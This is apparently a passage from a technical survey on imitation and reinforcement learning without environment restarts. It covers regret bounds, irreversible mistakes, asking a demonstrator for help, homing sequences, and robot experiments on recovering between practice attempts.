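Most of this work treats labels or demonstrations as the scarce resource. Certik (2026), in *Learning from First Discrepancies with Joint Reset and Pilot Guarantees*, instead tries to minimise the number of restarts. In Certik's setting, a run consists of up to D yes-or-no decisions and stops at the first wrong one, so the learner sees nothing after that mistake. If some candidate rule makes no mistakes, about (d + 1)D/ε runs are enough to find a rule that fails in at most a fraction ε of runs, where d measures the flexibility of the class of rules. With d = 10, D = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 11,000 runs, leaving out constants and logarithms. If every rule makes mistakes, the number can rise to about (d + 1)D/ε², and Certik proves that in the worst case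 no method can do substantially better. The setting is narrower than imitation learning, because the rule affects only when a run stops, not which decisions come up. Each run is also a fresh draw from one fixed distribution.

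## Why the proofs need the restart

According to Cohen and colleagues, all the formal work on imitation before theirs studied repeated episodes of finite length, where each sequence of episodes was, as a whole, independent and identically distributed. By formal work they mean theorems that bound how far an imitator can fall short. Syed and Schapire bound the reward it loses, Judah and colleagues the number of labels it needs, and Ross and colleagues its total cost. Cohen and colleagues set aside research on inferring a demonstrator's goals and on matching only some outcomes of its behaviour. They also reviewed several experiments in which an imitator asks for help when unsure, and found that those environments restarted too.

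The claim is right about imitation, though "identically distributed" is too strong for DAgger, which trains repeatedly on the imitator's own episodes. Its policy changes from round to round, so the distribution of episodes changes too. DAgger requires only that every episode be a fresh start for the current policy. Earlier formal work also studied learning from a demonstrator without restarts, but for programs that seek reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) cites two such results from 2019, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, both for environments with finitely many states. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a program called Mentee, which lets a demonstrator explore for it. In the limit, Mentee obtains at least as much reward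 as the demonstrator and stops deferring to it. These guarantees are about reward, so they don't establish whether other events unfold as they would have under the demonstrator.

Proofs about imitation learning use restarts to justify four assumptions: that episodes are independent draws, that one mistake adds at most T (the episode length) to the total loss, that the learner can revisit the situations its own errors produce, and that starting states have the same distribution in training and in use.

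### Independent draws

In the argument behind Foster and colleagues' bound, a candidate policy that departs from the demonstrator in a fraction p of episodes agrees with all n recordings with probability (1 − p)^n. This formula assumes that the recordings are independent. Suppose a candidate drives exactly like the demonstrator except in the one town in ten where traffic keeps to the left. If each of 50 recordings comes from a randomly chosen town, the chance that none of them reveals the flaw is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If all 50 come from one stay in a randomly chosen town, the chance is 90%, and another 5,000 recordings from the same stay would not reduce it.

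DAgger's proof needs a little less. For each episode, Ross and colleagues take the difference between the current policy's true average loss and its loss in that episode. Given everything that happened earlier, this difference is zero on average, so the running total behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game (a martingale). A standard inequality for martingales then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most

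$$\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{mN}},$$

where N is the number of rounds, m the number of episodes in each, and $\ell_{\max}$ the largest possible loss per step. With $\ell_{\max}=1$ and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.024 for 10,000 episodes and 0.24 for 100. For a single episode it is 2.4, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The differences average zero because each episode is a fresh sample of what the current policy does from the start. Without restarts, a weaker property still holds, which is that the demonstrator's next action is a draw from $\pi^d(\cdot\mid h_{<t})$ whatever the history. A learner can therefore score its candidates on one-step predictions along its single history, and the fair-game argument applies to those scores. But a good score so far does not show that a candidate will predict well in new kinds of situations. To draw conclusions about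 future predictions, Cohen and colleagues use realizability, the assumption that the demonstrator's true policy is among the learner's possibly infinite set of candidates and has positive prior weight.

### A limit on the cost of a mistake

The T²ε bound for behaviour cloning multiplies the probability of a first mistake at step t by T − t + 1, the number of steps left before the restart. Without a restart, if a mistake causes a loss of 1 at every step from then on and the error rate is 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 over the first 100 steps, 368 over 1,000 and about 9,000 over 10,000. The average loss per step rises from 5% of the maximum to 90% and tends towards 100%, even though the imitator still predicts the demonstrator equally well.

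Recoverability can replace the restart here. If one error adds at most u to the total loss once the demonstrator takes over, the uTε bound (with ε measured on the imitator's own states) is uε per step, however long the run. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small if the environment mixes rapidly under the demonstrator's control, meaning that the distribution of states soon stops depending on the starting state. If the influence of the starting state decays like $e^{-\lambda k}$ over k steps, u is of order $1/(1-e^{-\lambda})$, which is about 10 for λ = 0.1 and 100 for λ = 0.01. The influence of entering a permanent trap never decays, so this estimate does not apply to environments that contain one.

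Another possibility is to discount future losses. If a loss k steps ahead counts 0.99^k times as much as a loss now, a permanent loss of 1 per step adds up to 100. But all losses more than about 460 steps ahead together have less than 1% of the total weight, so the sum is finite only because distant losses count for very little.

Both approaches still assume that the loss per step has an upper limit, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that it does in the real world. They argue that people put up with mishaps that have a one-in-ten chance, but keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1%. The rarer an event is when people are in control, the worse it may be, so an imitator that raised the chance of one event from one in a billion to 1% would be much more worrying than one that raised the chance of another from 1% to 2%. Under a theorem that assumes a bounded loss, these two increases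 can count as equally bad. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer to limit how far the probability of an event can rise, without assuming a limit on how bad the event is.

### Returning to the scene of an error

DAgger and forward training measure the imitator's error rate on the states it reaches itself. When the dynamics are unknown, the learner can sample those states only by running the policy, so repeated sampling requires repeated runs.

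Ross and colleagues tested both methods in a racing game that returned the kart to the middle of its floating track whenever it fell off. Cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of data per round, and its kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15. Without the restarts, the first fall would have prevented any later rounds.

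In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The demonstrator, a planning program with full access to the state of the game, always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings did not show how to get free. Policies trained interactively learned to get free because they got stuck again in later rounds, and the demonstrator labelled those situations.

Without restarts, a learner may have only one chance to act correctly in a situation, even if it has ruined nothing. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot whose conversation partner never returns to the same state.

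A learner does not need to revisit a state if it can ask the demonstrator before acting there the first time, or if an answer in one state also applies to similar ones. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. The learner can then return to a state without a restart, but the assumption also rules out irreversible mistakes.

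### The same start in training and in use

The theorems apply an error rate from training to later use. This is valid if later episodes are drawn from the same distribution as the training episodes, and a weaker bound holds if the distributions differ by a limited amount. Suppose the starting states in use come from a distribution that gives no state more than C times its probability under the training distribution $\nu_0$. If a policy departs from the demonstrator in a fraction p of episodes that start from $\nu_0$, it will do so in at most a fraction Cp of episodes in use. For C = 5, a failure rate of 1% becomes at most 5%.

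Without restarts, use begins in whatever state training ended in. If $\nu_0$ assigns that state zero probability, no finite C is large enough. One can still assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout, even if the situations in which the imitator has to apply it change.

### One long episode, or training before use

The existing theorems give no useful guarantee when an agent's whole working life is treated as a single episode. They still hold, because an episode can be of any length, but the sample is then only one recording. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and a possible loss of 1 per step, Foster and colleagues' bound for n = 1 is 140T, although the loss cannot exceed T. The T²ε bound also exceeds T once T passes 1/ε, which is 1,000 steps at an error rate of 0.001.

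A better proof would not help much, because the actual loss in the example with permanent penalties is already about 9,000 after 10,000 steps. The proposal is also odd in practice, because the single recording would have to cover the demonstrator's entire time in the environment, leaving nothing for the imitator to do.

A more common suggestion is to train the imitator where mistakes do no harm and then deploy it. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumes the situations the imitator meets after deployment will not drift so far from the training data that the data become irrelevant.

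The imitator's own errors can cause such drift. If an imitator of a deterministic demonstrator has a 0.001 chance of error at each step, the chance that it has matched the demonstrator so far is 90% after 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 5,000. After the first error, there is no restart to return the imitator to situations like those in the demonstrations.

The environment can also change for reasons unrelated to the imitator. A program trained on one year of a company's correspondence may have to answer questions about new products the next year. An accurate simulation of the whole period would solve the problem, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet real-world situations that their training did not include.

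### Heaven or Hell

Without restarts, no learner can guarantee good performance on some problems unless it has outside help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which.

Suppose that from step 2 onward, Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. Compared with a demonstrator who goes to Heaven, an agent that makes the wrong choice has a regret of T − 1. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of (T − 1)/2.

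No other rule does better in the worst case. An agent that goes left with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)(T − 1) if Heaven is on the left and p(T − 1) if it is on the right, and the larger of these is at least (T − 1)/2. Over a million steps, that is about 500,000. The average regret per step stays close to one half however long the run is.

Now suppose the environment restarts every 100 steps and Heaven is always on the same side. The agent loses 49.5 on average in the first episode and nothing after that, because it knows which way to go. Over a million steps, its average regret is about 0.00005 per step. Without restarts, the agent could avoid even this loss by asking the demonstrator once before its first move.

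### Why a few queries may not be enough

One query solves Heaven or Hell, but Plaut and colleagues proved that occasional queries are not enough in general.

In the model, the learner receives an input at each of T steps and either chooses an action or asks the demonstrator. The payoff of an action is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. Regret is the demonstrator's probability of doing so minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

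By the theorem, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1 if the number of queries grows more slowly than T. In the examples used to prove this, the demonstrator is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

This holds even though the model lets the learner transfer advice between similar inputs. If it uses the demonstrator's action for input x′ when the actual input is x, the payoff differs from that of the demonstrator's own choice by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The proof constructs a problem that respects this condition:

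1. The inputs are independent, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Divide the range into f equal sections, and toss a coin for each to decide which action is safe there.
2. The safe action has no risk. The risk of the other action is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating the similarity condition.
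3. An answer in one section gives no information about any other. If the learner makes at most g queries and f is much larger than g, it has to guess in most sections, and half of its guesses are wrong.
4. Set f to about √(gT), which is much larger than g but much smaller than T.

The last step needs enough sections that the learner can't ask about all of them, but few enough that mistakes remain sufficiently serious. If there were as many sections as steps, then for L = 1 and large T, even a learner that chose wrongly at every step would have about a 61% chance or better of avoiding catastrophe.

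If T = 100 million, g = 10,000 and L = 1, then f is a million. The queries reach at most 1% of the sections. No action has a risk above one in two million, but the learner makes about 50 million wrong choices, each with an average risk of one in four million. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million. The published proof uses looser constants, but the limit is the same.

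This learner does very well by the usual standard in learning theory, that average regret per step should tend to zero. Its wrong choices add an average risk of only one in eight million per step. It still fails because small risks accumulate, a single catastrophe is final, and it gets no feedback about the sections where it has not asked. Dependence between situations does not cause the failure, since the inputs are independent.

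Without the similarity condition, even a very simple demonstrator can be too hard to imitate safely. Plaut and colleagues consider one that takes action 1 in a single hidden section and action 0 everywhere else, and they treat any departure from its policy as fatal. With the same numbers as before, 10,000 queries will probably miss the hidden section, while about 100 inputs will fall in it. A learner that always chooses action 0 fails at the first of those inputs, and a learner that chooses action 1 in a section it has not queried is almost certainly wrong. Either way, the chance of catastrophe is about 99%.

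In both theorems, the worst-case demonstrator can depend on T, with a finer division into sections for longer runs. The theorems do not rule out guarantees for one fixed demonstrator whose policy has a fixed prior weight. Guarantees are also possible under the similarity condition if the class of candidate policies is simple enough. The theorems also do not apply to a learner that keeps asking the demonstrator at a constant fraction of steps forever, but such a learner never becomes independent of the demonstrator.

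### Judging a learner from inside a trap

Some definitions of success hide the cost of irreversible mistakes. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if it plays optimally in the limit in every environment of a given class. If $V^\pi(h)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy π after history h, and $V^*(h)$ is the most that any policy could obtain from there, the condition is

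$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Both terms use the agent's own history. Once an agent has gone to Hell, it gets a reward of 0 from then on, as would any other policy from the same position. The difference between the terms is therefore zero, and the agent satisfies the condition. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally".

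Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use a definition of regret that does count the trap. Let $s_t$ be the learner's states, $a_t$ its actions and r the reward, and let $s_t^d$ be the states the demonstrator would have reached alone from the same start. The regret is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t^d,\pi^d(s_t^d))-r(s_t,\pi^d(s_t))\big]}_{\text{worse states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^d(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{worse actions}}$$

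For an agent in Hell, the first part is T − 1 and the second is 0, so the agent would get a perfect score on a measure that includes only the second part.

The same thing can happen in imitation learning if the only cost is disagreement with the demonstrator in the imitator's current state. Ross and colleagues point out that u is then at most 1, because a demonstrator that takes over never disagrees with itself. By this measure, a driver who goes into a ditch and then does what the demonstrator would do there has made only one mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of whole histories from the first step.

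### What an imitator does not have to learn

An agent that seeks the highest possible reward in an unknown environment has to find out whether actions it has neglected might be better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* shows that an agent must keep trying everything to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

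An imitator has no need to explore in this way. It has to learn the demonstrator's policy $\pi^d$, but it does not have to learn how the environment μ works. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the actions and the probabilities of the observations. If a learner compares two candidate policies, π and π′, on a history in which the demonstrator chose the actions, the probabilities of the observations are the same for both and cancel out:

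$$\frac{P^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})}{P^{\pi'}_{\mu}(h_{<t})}=\prod_{k<t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})}{\pi'(a_k\mid h_{<k})}.$$

The learner can therefore tell which candidate fits the demonstrator better without any model of the environment. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues find it unremarkable that their guarantee assumes so little about the environment. They consider it much more significant that the guarantee assumes so little about the demonstrator.

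In Heaven or Hell, an imitator that has seen the demonstrator go left can go left too, without finding out what is on the right. But if the demonstrator goes to Hell, a faithful imitator will follow.

Imitation can be difficult even when the environment is simple. In the example with a million sections, the inputs are random and the learner's actions don't affect them. The learner fails because the demonstrator's policy has no pattern that the learner could infer from a few answers.

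## Environments that never restart but allow recovery

An environment can run forever without a restart and still let a learner correct every mistake. Heaven or Hell never restarts, and the learner can't undo its first choice, but these are separate properties. A restart comes from outside the environment and replaces the whole situation, while recovery happens inside it through the learner's own later actions. There are ordinary examples of environments with both restarts and recovery, with only one of them, and with neither.

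| | Later actions can repair a mistake | No later action can repair a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The environment restarts | A simulated car drifts in its lane during a 100-step episode and steers back | A character in a video game falls into a pit and stays there until the next game |
| The environment never restarts | A robot arm opens and closes the same door for months | A gardening robot fells an old oak |

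In the bottom left cell, the damage lasts until the learner recovers, rather than until the next restart as in the top right cell, so it matters how long recovery takes.

### Communicating environments and their diameter

An MDP is communicating if, from every state, some policy leads to every other state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how well connected such an environment is by its diameter,

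$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\big[\tau_\pi(s\to s')\big],$$

where $\tau_\pi(s\to s')$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from s to s′. The diameter is thus the average length of the hardest journey in the environment, if the learner goes the best way. In a corridor of 21 rooms, with one move per step, D is 20. If the door to the last room sticks and opens on only one try in 1,000, D is about 1,000. If a door locks for good behind anyone who goes through it, no policy leads back and D is infinite.

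Plaut and colleagues study the wider class of multichain MDPs, which may contain doors of this last kind. They group earlier research that assumes periodic restarts with research that assumes communicating MDPs, because both assumptions allow a learner to make up for any error by doing well enough later. Papers differ in what they mean by "ergodic". Sharma and colleagues call an environment ergodic if the agent can reverse any transition, while Jaksch and colleagues use the word for the stricter condition that every policy eventually reaches every state.

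A finite diameter D limits how much reward a learner can lose through one mistake. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of any two states differ by at most D, because a learner in the worse state could reach the better one in at most D steps on average and would lose at most 1 per step on the way. Ross and Bagnell's recoverability constant u is the most reward a learner can lose through one wrong action if the demonstrator then takes over. If the demonstrator is optimal, u is therefore at most D + 1.

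There is no such limit for other demonstrators, because D measures the quickest way back, which they may not know. A person who has only driven on the road may leave a car in a ditch forever, although reversing would get it out. An imitator of that person could lose an unlimited amount through one mistake, even in an environment with a small diameter.

### Learning from one history, at a price

Jaksch and colleagues proved that a reward-seeking learner can do well in any communicating MDP without restarts. They measure its performance by regret, which after T steps is Tρ* minus the total reward the learner collected, where ρ* is the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain. In a communicating MDP, ρ* is the same from every starting state, so it remains achievable after an early mistake.

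Their algorithm, UCRL2, repeats four steps:

1. For each state and action, it computes the average reward so far and how often each next state followed.
2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with these figures.
3. It picks the MDP in this set that promises the highest average reward, and computes a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state.

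Jaksch and colleagues call each round an "episode", but the environment never restarts, so each round begins in the state where the last one ended. The optimism in step 3 drives the exploration, because when a policy collects less reward than its MDP predicted, the resulting data rule that MDP out. While testing a policy, the learner may end up in a bad part of the environment and then need up to D steps on average to get back.

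With S states and A actions, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step tends to zero. But its constants are large, so for 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 3 trillion steps. The number of steps needed grows at least as fast as the square of the diameter, so a diameter of 200 requires over 100 times as many.

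Every algorithm's worst-case regret grows with the diameter D. Jaksch and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that T is at least DSA and that D, S and A are not too small. A later algorithm lowered the upper bound to the same order, up to logarithmic factors.

The method can also handle an environment that changes occasionally. If the rules change ℓ − 1 times and the diameter never exceeds D, a learner that discards its records on a fixed schedule, without resetting the environment, has regret of order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt{A}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

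These theorems concern average reward, so the effect of any finite period of bad behaviour, even one of a trillion steps, eventually shrinks to zero. The learner can also try everything, because D limits how much reward each attempt can lose. An imitator can do neither, because it has to match the demonstrator from the first step.

### Homing sequences

UCRL2 always observes its current state. Learning is harder when the state is hidden, because the learner may not detect when it has returned to an earlier state. Computer scientists first solved this problem for finite automata, machines with a finite number of hidden states. Each input changes the state and produces an output, with no randomness.

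A homing sequence is a fixed series of inputs whose outputs reveal the state in which the machine ends up. For example, suppose four rooms form a ring, room 1 has a red lamp, the others have white ones, and the only move is clockwise to the next room. Two people who start in different rooms and make the same number of moves will never end up in the same room, so no series of moves can act as a true restart. But three moves are enough for a homing sequence. Somebody who sees white, white, red after the three moves is now in room 1. White, red, white means room 2, red, white, white means room 3, and three whites mean room 4.

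Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences*, used this idea to run a learning algorithm that needs restarts on a machine that has none. Their learner keeps a separate copy of the algorithm for each series of outputs the homing sequence can produce. When a copy needs a restart, the learner performs the homing sequence and switches to the copy for the outputs it has just seen. Each copy therefore resumes from the same state every time, which serves as its restart.

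The learner has to work out a homing sequence as it goes. It also needs a teacher to point out errors in its hypotheses. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* gives a method that also uses homing sequences but needs no teacher. The method works for machines in which a random walk soon visits every state.

Homing sequences are reasonably short. Every machine with n states, none of them redundant, has one whose length is of order n², a result that *Randomized parallel algorithms for the homing sequence problem* (Ravikumar and Xiong, 1996) describes as well known. For 100 states that is about 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants. A machine with a trap also has a homing sequence, but the learner can only use it to find out that it is in the trap.

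### Approximate restarts, step by step

Most environments involve chance, so their outputs do not reveal the hidden state exactly. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005) extended homing to this case in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the learner receives observations but does not see the state. Their learner tries to reach a fixed probability distribution over the hidden states, without needing to know what that distribution is.

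Let H(B) be the distribution of the hidden state after k steps of some homing procedure, if the distribution before it was B. The procedure is an approximate restart with error ε if

$$\lVert H(B_1)-H(B_2)\rVert_1\le\varepsilon$$

for every pair of starting distributions B₁ and B₂. The left-hand side adds up the differences in probability over all states. With an error of 0, it would be an exact restart.

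Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the environment is connected, meaning that from any state some strategy has a positive chance of reaching any other. The learner can then recover by acting at random, because the starting state gradually stops affecting where a random walk ends up. The walk must include random pauses, because in an environment that alternates between two states, a learner that took exactly 50 steps would always end where it started. If the environment does not allow waiting, the learner skips the pauses in its plan, so the number of real steps varies at random. For some number of steps K, the error of this procedure is below one half.

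Each repetition of the procedure multiplies the error bound by $1/2$, so after ℓ repetitions the error is at most $(1/2)^{\ell}$. If each repetition takes $K = 50$ steps, ten repetitions take 500 steps and bring the error below one in a thousand.

The learner explores in phases t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase t, it considers every policy that chooses actions from the last t observations. It runs each policy for t steps, homes, and repeats this until it has a reliable average of the policy's reward. The averages for different policies are comparable because every trial starts from almost the same distribution.

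**Exploiting.** The learner runs the policy with the best average for t steps, then homes. It repeats this long enough for the rewards to outweigh those of all earlier exploration and of the next exploration, then moves on to phase t + 1.

The learner never stops homing, but homing takes a shrinking share of its time. If the permitted error is 1/t, each stretch of t useful steps requires about K log₂ t steps of homing. For K = 50, homing takes a third of the learner's time when t is 1,000 and less than 1% when t is 100,000. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the learner's average reward approaches the best possible.

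The search is too slow to be practical. With two actions and two observations, a policy that uses the last ten observations has to specify an action for each of 1,024 sequences, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such policies, more than 10³⁰⁸. A second algorithm in the same paper builds a model of what the learner will observe after each short history. The time it needs grows exponentially with the time the optimal strategy takes to come close to its long-run average, but does not depend on the number of hidden states.

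An imitator could in principle use the same procedure to supply approximate restarts to a method such as DAgger. But while it walks at random, it isn't doing what the demonstrator would do, and in many places a careful demonstrator would especially want to avoid random actions. The procedure also requires a connected environment. If the environment has a one-way door, a random walk will eventually go through it. Even-Dar and colleagues remark that if the environment is not connected, the most a learner could hope for is the best average reward within one of its connected parts. The learner's early steps may determine which part that is.

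### Discounting as a hidden restart

Many papers avoid fixed episodes by discounting, so that a reward k steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as a reward now. This is mathematically equivalent to a run that may end after any step. If it ends with probability 1 − γ each time, it is still going after k steps with probability $\gamma^k$, and the expected total reward before it ends is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb E[r_k],$$

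which is the discounted sum. A discount of 0.99 therefore has the same effect as ending each step with probability 0.01. The average run lasts 100 steps, and if a step can cost at most 1, no mistake can cost more than 100. In Sharma and colleagues' model, where the environment restarts with probability ε at each step, this corresponds to ε = 0.01, at the frequent end of the range for ordinary benchmarks. Jaksch and colleagues likewise compare discounted learning to trials of constant length from a fixed starting state.

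Discounting can affect only how rewards are counted, while the environment carries on and the consequences of a mistake remain. In other work, the environment really does restart. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study a learner whose environment continues with probability γ after each step and otherwise draws a new state from the starting distribution $\nu_0$. "Infinite-horizon" describes the sum they maximise, but the learner experiences a series of episodes of random length. They call the restarts "absolutely necessary" in their setting unless one makes strong assumptions about how the environment moves from state to state.

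The demonstrations depend on restarts as well. Moulin and colleagues assume that the state and action in each example come from the demonstrator's discounted occupancy measure,

$$\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,P(s_k=s,\,a_k=a),$$

where the demonstrator starts from $\nu_0$. To draw one example, a researcher could start the environment, let the demonstrator act, stop with probability 1 − γ after each step, and keep only the last state and action. A sample of 10,000 independent examples collected like this needs 10,000 fresh starts.

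Their learner sees only certain features of each example, which may not reveal the demonstrator's action. It might, for instance, learn to drive from a video that shows the car's movements but not the driver's hands. However many examples it has, it must practice in the environment to find out which actions produce those movements. The theorem assumes that transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of known features. With H = 1/(1 − γ), d features, A actions and an acceptable loss of Δ, the guarantee requires on the order of $d^3H^{9/2}\log A/\Delta^2$ episodes. For γ = 0.99, ten features and a loss of 1 out of a possible 100, that is about 10¹² restarts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

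Moulin and colleagues also report that they tried and failed to extend their method to reward-seeking learners without discounting. Existing methods for that problem either have weaker guarantees or rely on computations that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

### What robots lose without restarts

In a communicating environment, a way back always exists, but a robot still has to find it. In 2021, Sharma and colleagues tested how well robots do this, using reinforcement learning on six simulated tasks. They compared training in which every attempt began from a fresh start with training in which the robot went 100,000 to 400,000 steps between restarts, typically about a thousand times as long. In both cases, they tested the final policy from fresh starts and averaged the results over five runs.

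| Task | Frequent restarts | Rare restarts, ordinary method | Rare restarts, best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug on a table | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Closing a door | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserting a peg | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Operating kitchen fittings | 1,204 | −2,705 | −2,639 |
| Picking up a light bulb | 2,029 | −239 | 729 |
| Walking to targets in a pen | −42 | −1,041 | −186 |

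The first three scores run from 0 to 1, and the others are total rewards, where higher is better. The special methods included training a second policy to undo the task, training a policy to seek out unfamiliar states, and choosing starting points for practice in a useful order. They solved the door and the mug but made almost no progress on the peg or the kitchen.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that restarts help by keeping the robot near the starting and target states. Without restarts, the gripper drifted into the corners of the table, the peg got stuck around the box it was meant to go into, and the walking robot wandered far from its targets. The robots had not learned to return from these situations, though returning may have been possible.

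Part of the loss came from the learning algorithm. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run on an endless plain, where it never had to return anywhere. It still learned much worse when they lengthened the time between restarts from 1,000 steps to 200,000. The algorithm estimated the value of each state from its estimate for the next one, and the long chain of estimates became unstable. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps, without changing the environment, largely solved the problem. The same change did not work for a simulated fish that had to reach a target, because the fish must swim away from the target before it can practise reaching it again.

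More recently, Wu and colleagues tried several ways to make up for rare restarts in their benchmark of pick-and-place tasks. Training the robot to put the objects back did no better than restarting on a fixed schedule, because the robot had to learn the extra task from scratch and could lose an object while learning it. Restarting more often early in training worked better. SpatialVLA reached a success rate of 40% when the scene restarted every four tasks for the first 600,000 steps and every 32 tasks after that, compared with 14% when restarts were rare throughout.

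Training with fewer restarts also has an advantage, because frequent restarts keep returning the learner to the same tidy scene and it learns little about any other. Wu and colleagues compared policies trained with a restart every four tasks and policies trained with a restart before every task. In scenes where objects touched or overlapped, SpatialVLA succeeded in 64% of trials with the rarer restarts and 55% with the more frequent ones. When it had to do several tasks in a row, its success rate on the second was 33% with the rarer restarts and 18% with the more frequent ones. Sharma and colleagues had found a similar effect when they started the mug from random positions. A policy trained with frequent restarts lost 37% of its performance, while two trained with rare restarts lost 2% and 14%.

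### An imitator on a real table

All these robots learned from reward. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a cheap robot arm and, in *Practice Is Not Free*, used it to test two policies trained only from demonstrations. One policy places a cube in a tray and the other returns it to the table, so each prepares the scene for the other.

The placing policy succeeded the first time it ran alone, then failed all five attempts when it alternated with the other policy. Every demonstration had begun with the arm in its home position, but in the loop each attempt began wherever the last one had left the arm. Returning the arm to its home position between attempts solved this. The cube was still not reset, and its position made a difference. The placing policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person had positioned the cube, and in 28 of 47 attempts in the loop. This comparison was not controlled,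 but it is consistent with the simulations.

The retrieving policy had a different weakness. In an early session it failed twice in a row, each time hovering a centimetre or two above the cube without going down to grasp it. The arm was free to move, but the policy had not learned what to do next. Telrandhe and Sharma added 25 demonstrations that began from such failures to the original 51. The policy succeeded in 3 of 6 attempts before this change and in 30 of 32 after it.

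Most failures in the later sessions were easy to recover from. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall rate. Recovery, which meant bringing the arm home and checking the cube's position, still took about a quarter of the robot's working time. Even-Dar and colleagues' learner can reduce this share by working longer between returns, which a robot with fixed-length tasks cannot do.

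Some developers now let AI systems organise a robot's practice. In *ENPIRE (2026)*, coding agents write programs that restore the scene for a real robot. For the task of inserting a graphics card into a computer, one such program finds the card with a camera, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position. *Find Something You Can't Do (2026)* describes a practice loop run by models that interpret images and text. Such systems can save people a lot of work, but they can't reverse changes that the robot is physically unable to undo.

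Whether a robot can recover from a mistake depends on the task. It can pull a card back out of its socket if it has done no damage, but in pick-and-place tasks an object can leave the arm's reach for good, as in Wu and colleagues' simulations. On Telrandhe and Sharma's table, a person took 130 seconds to fix one such incident. Whether an environment is communicating can therefore depend on whether someone is nearby to return the object, since without that person the robot cannot get back to every arrangement of the table.

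## Two test cases: driving one car and selling by email

Cohen and colleagues use driving and selling by email as their two examples. Mistakes on a public road or in emails to clients may be impossible to undo, whereas a person can put a lost cube back on a robot's table. In the first example, a driving agent's environment restarts if the agent gets a new car whenever it crashes or becomes hopelessly lost, but not if it has only one car. In the second, a program imitates a sales representative at a software company who emails potential clients. This environment doesn't restart, because nobody can reset a relationship with a real client.

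### A new car after each crash

Restarting a racing game resets the car, the road and the other drivers, so each start is independent of the last crash. A real replacement car arrives in the same city, among people who remember the crash. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that a failure may damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its plan. A spare car is therefore a complete remedy for getting lost, but for a crash only if nothing except the car was damaged.

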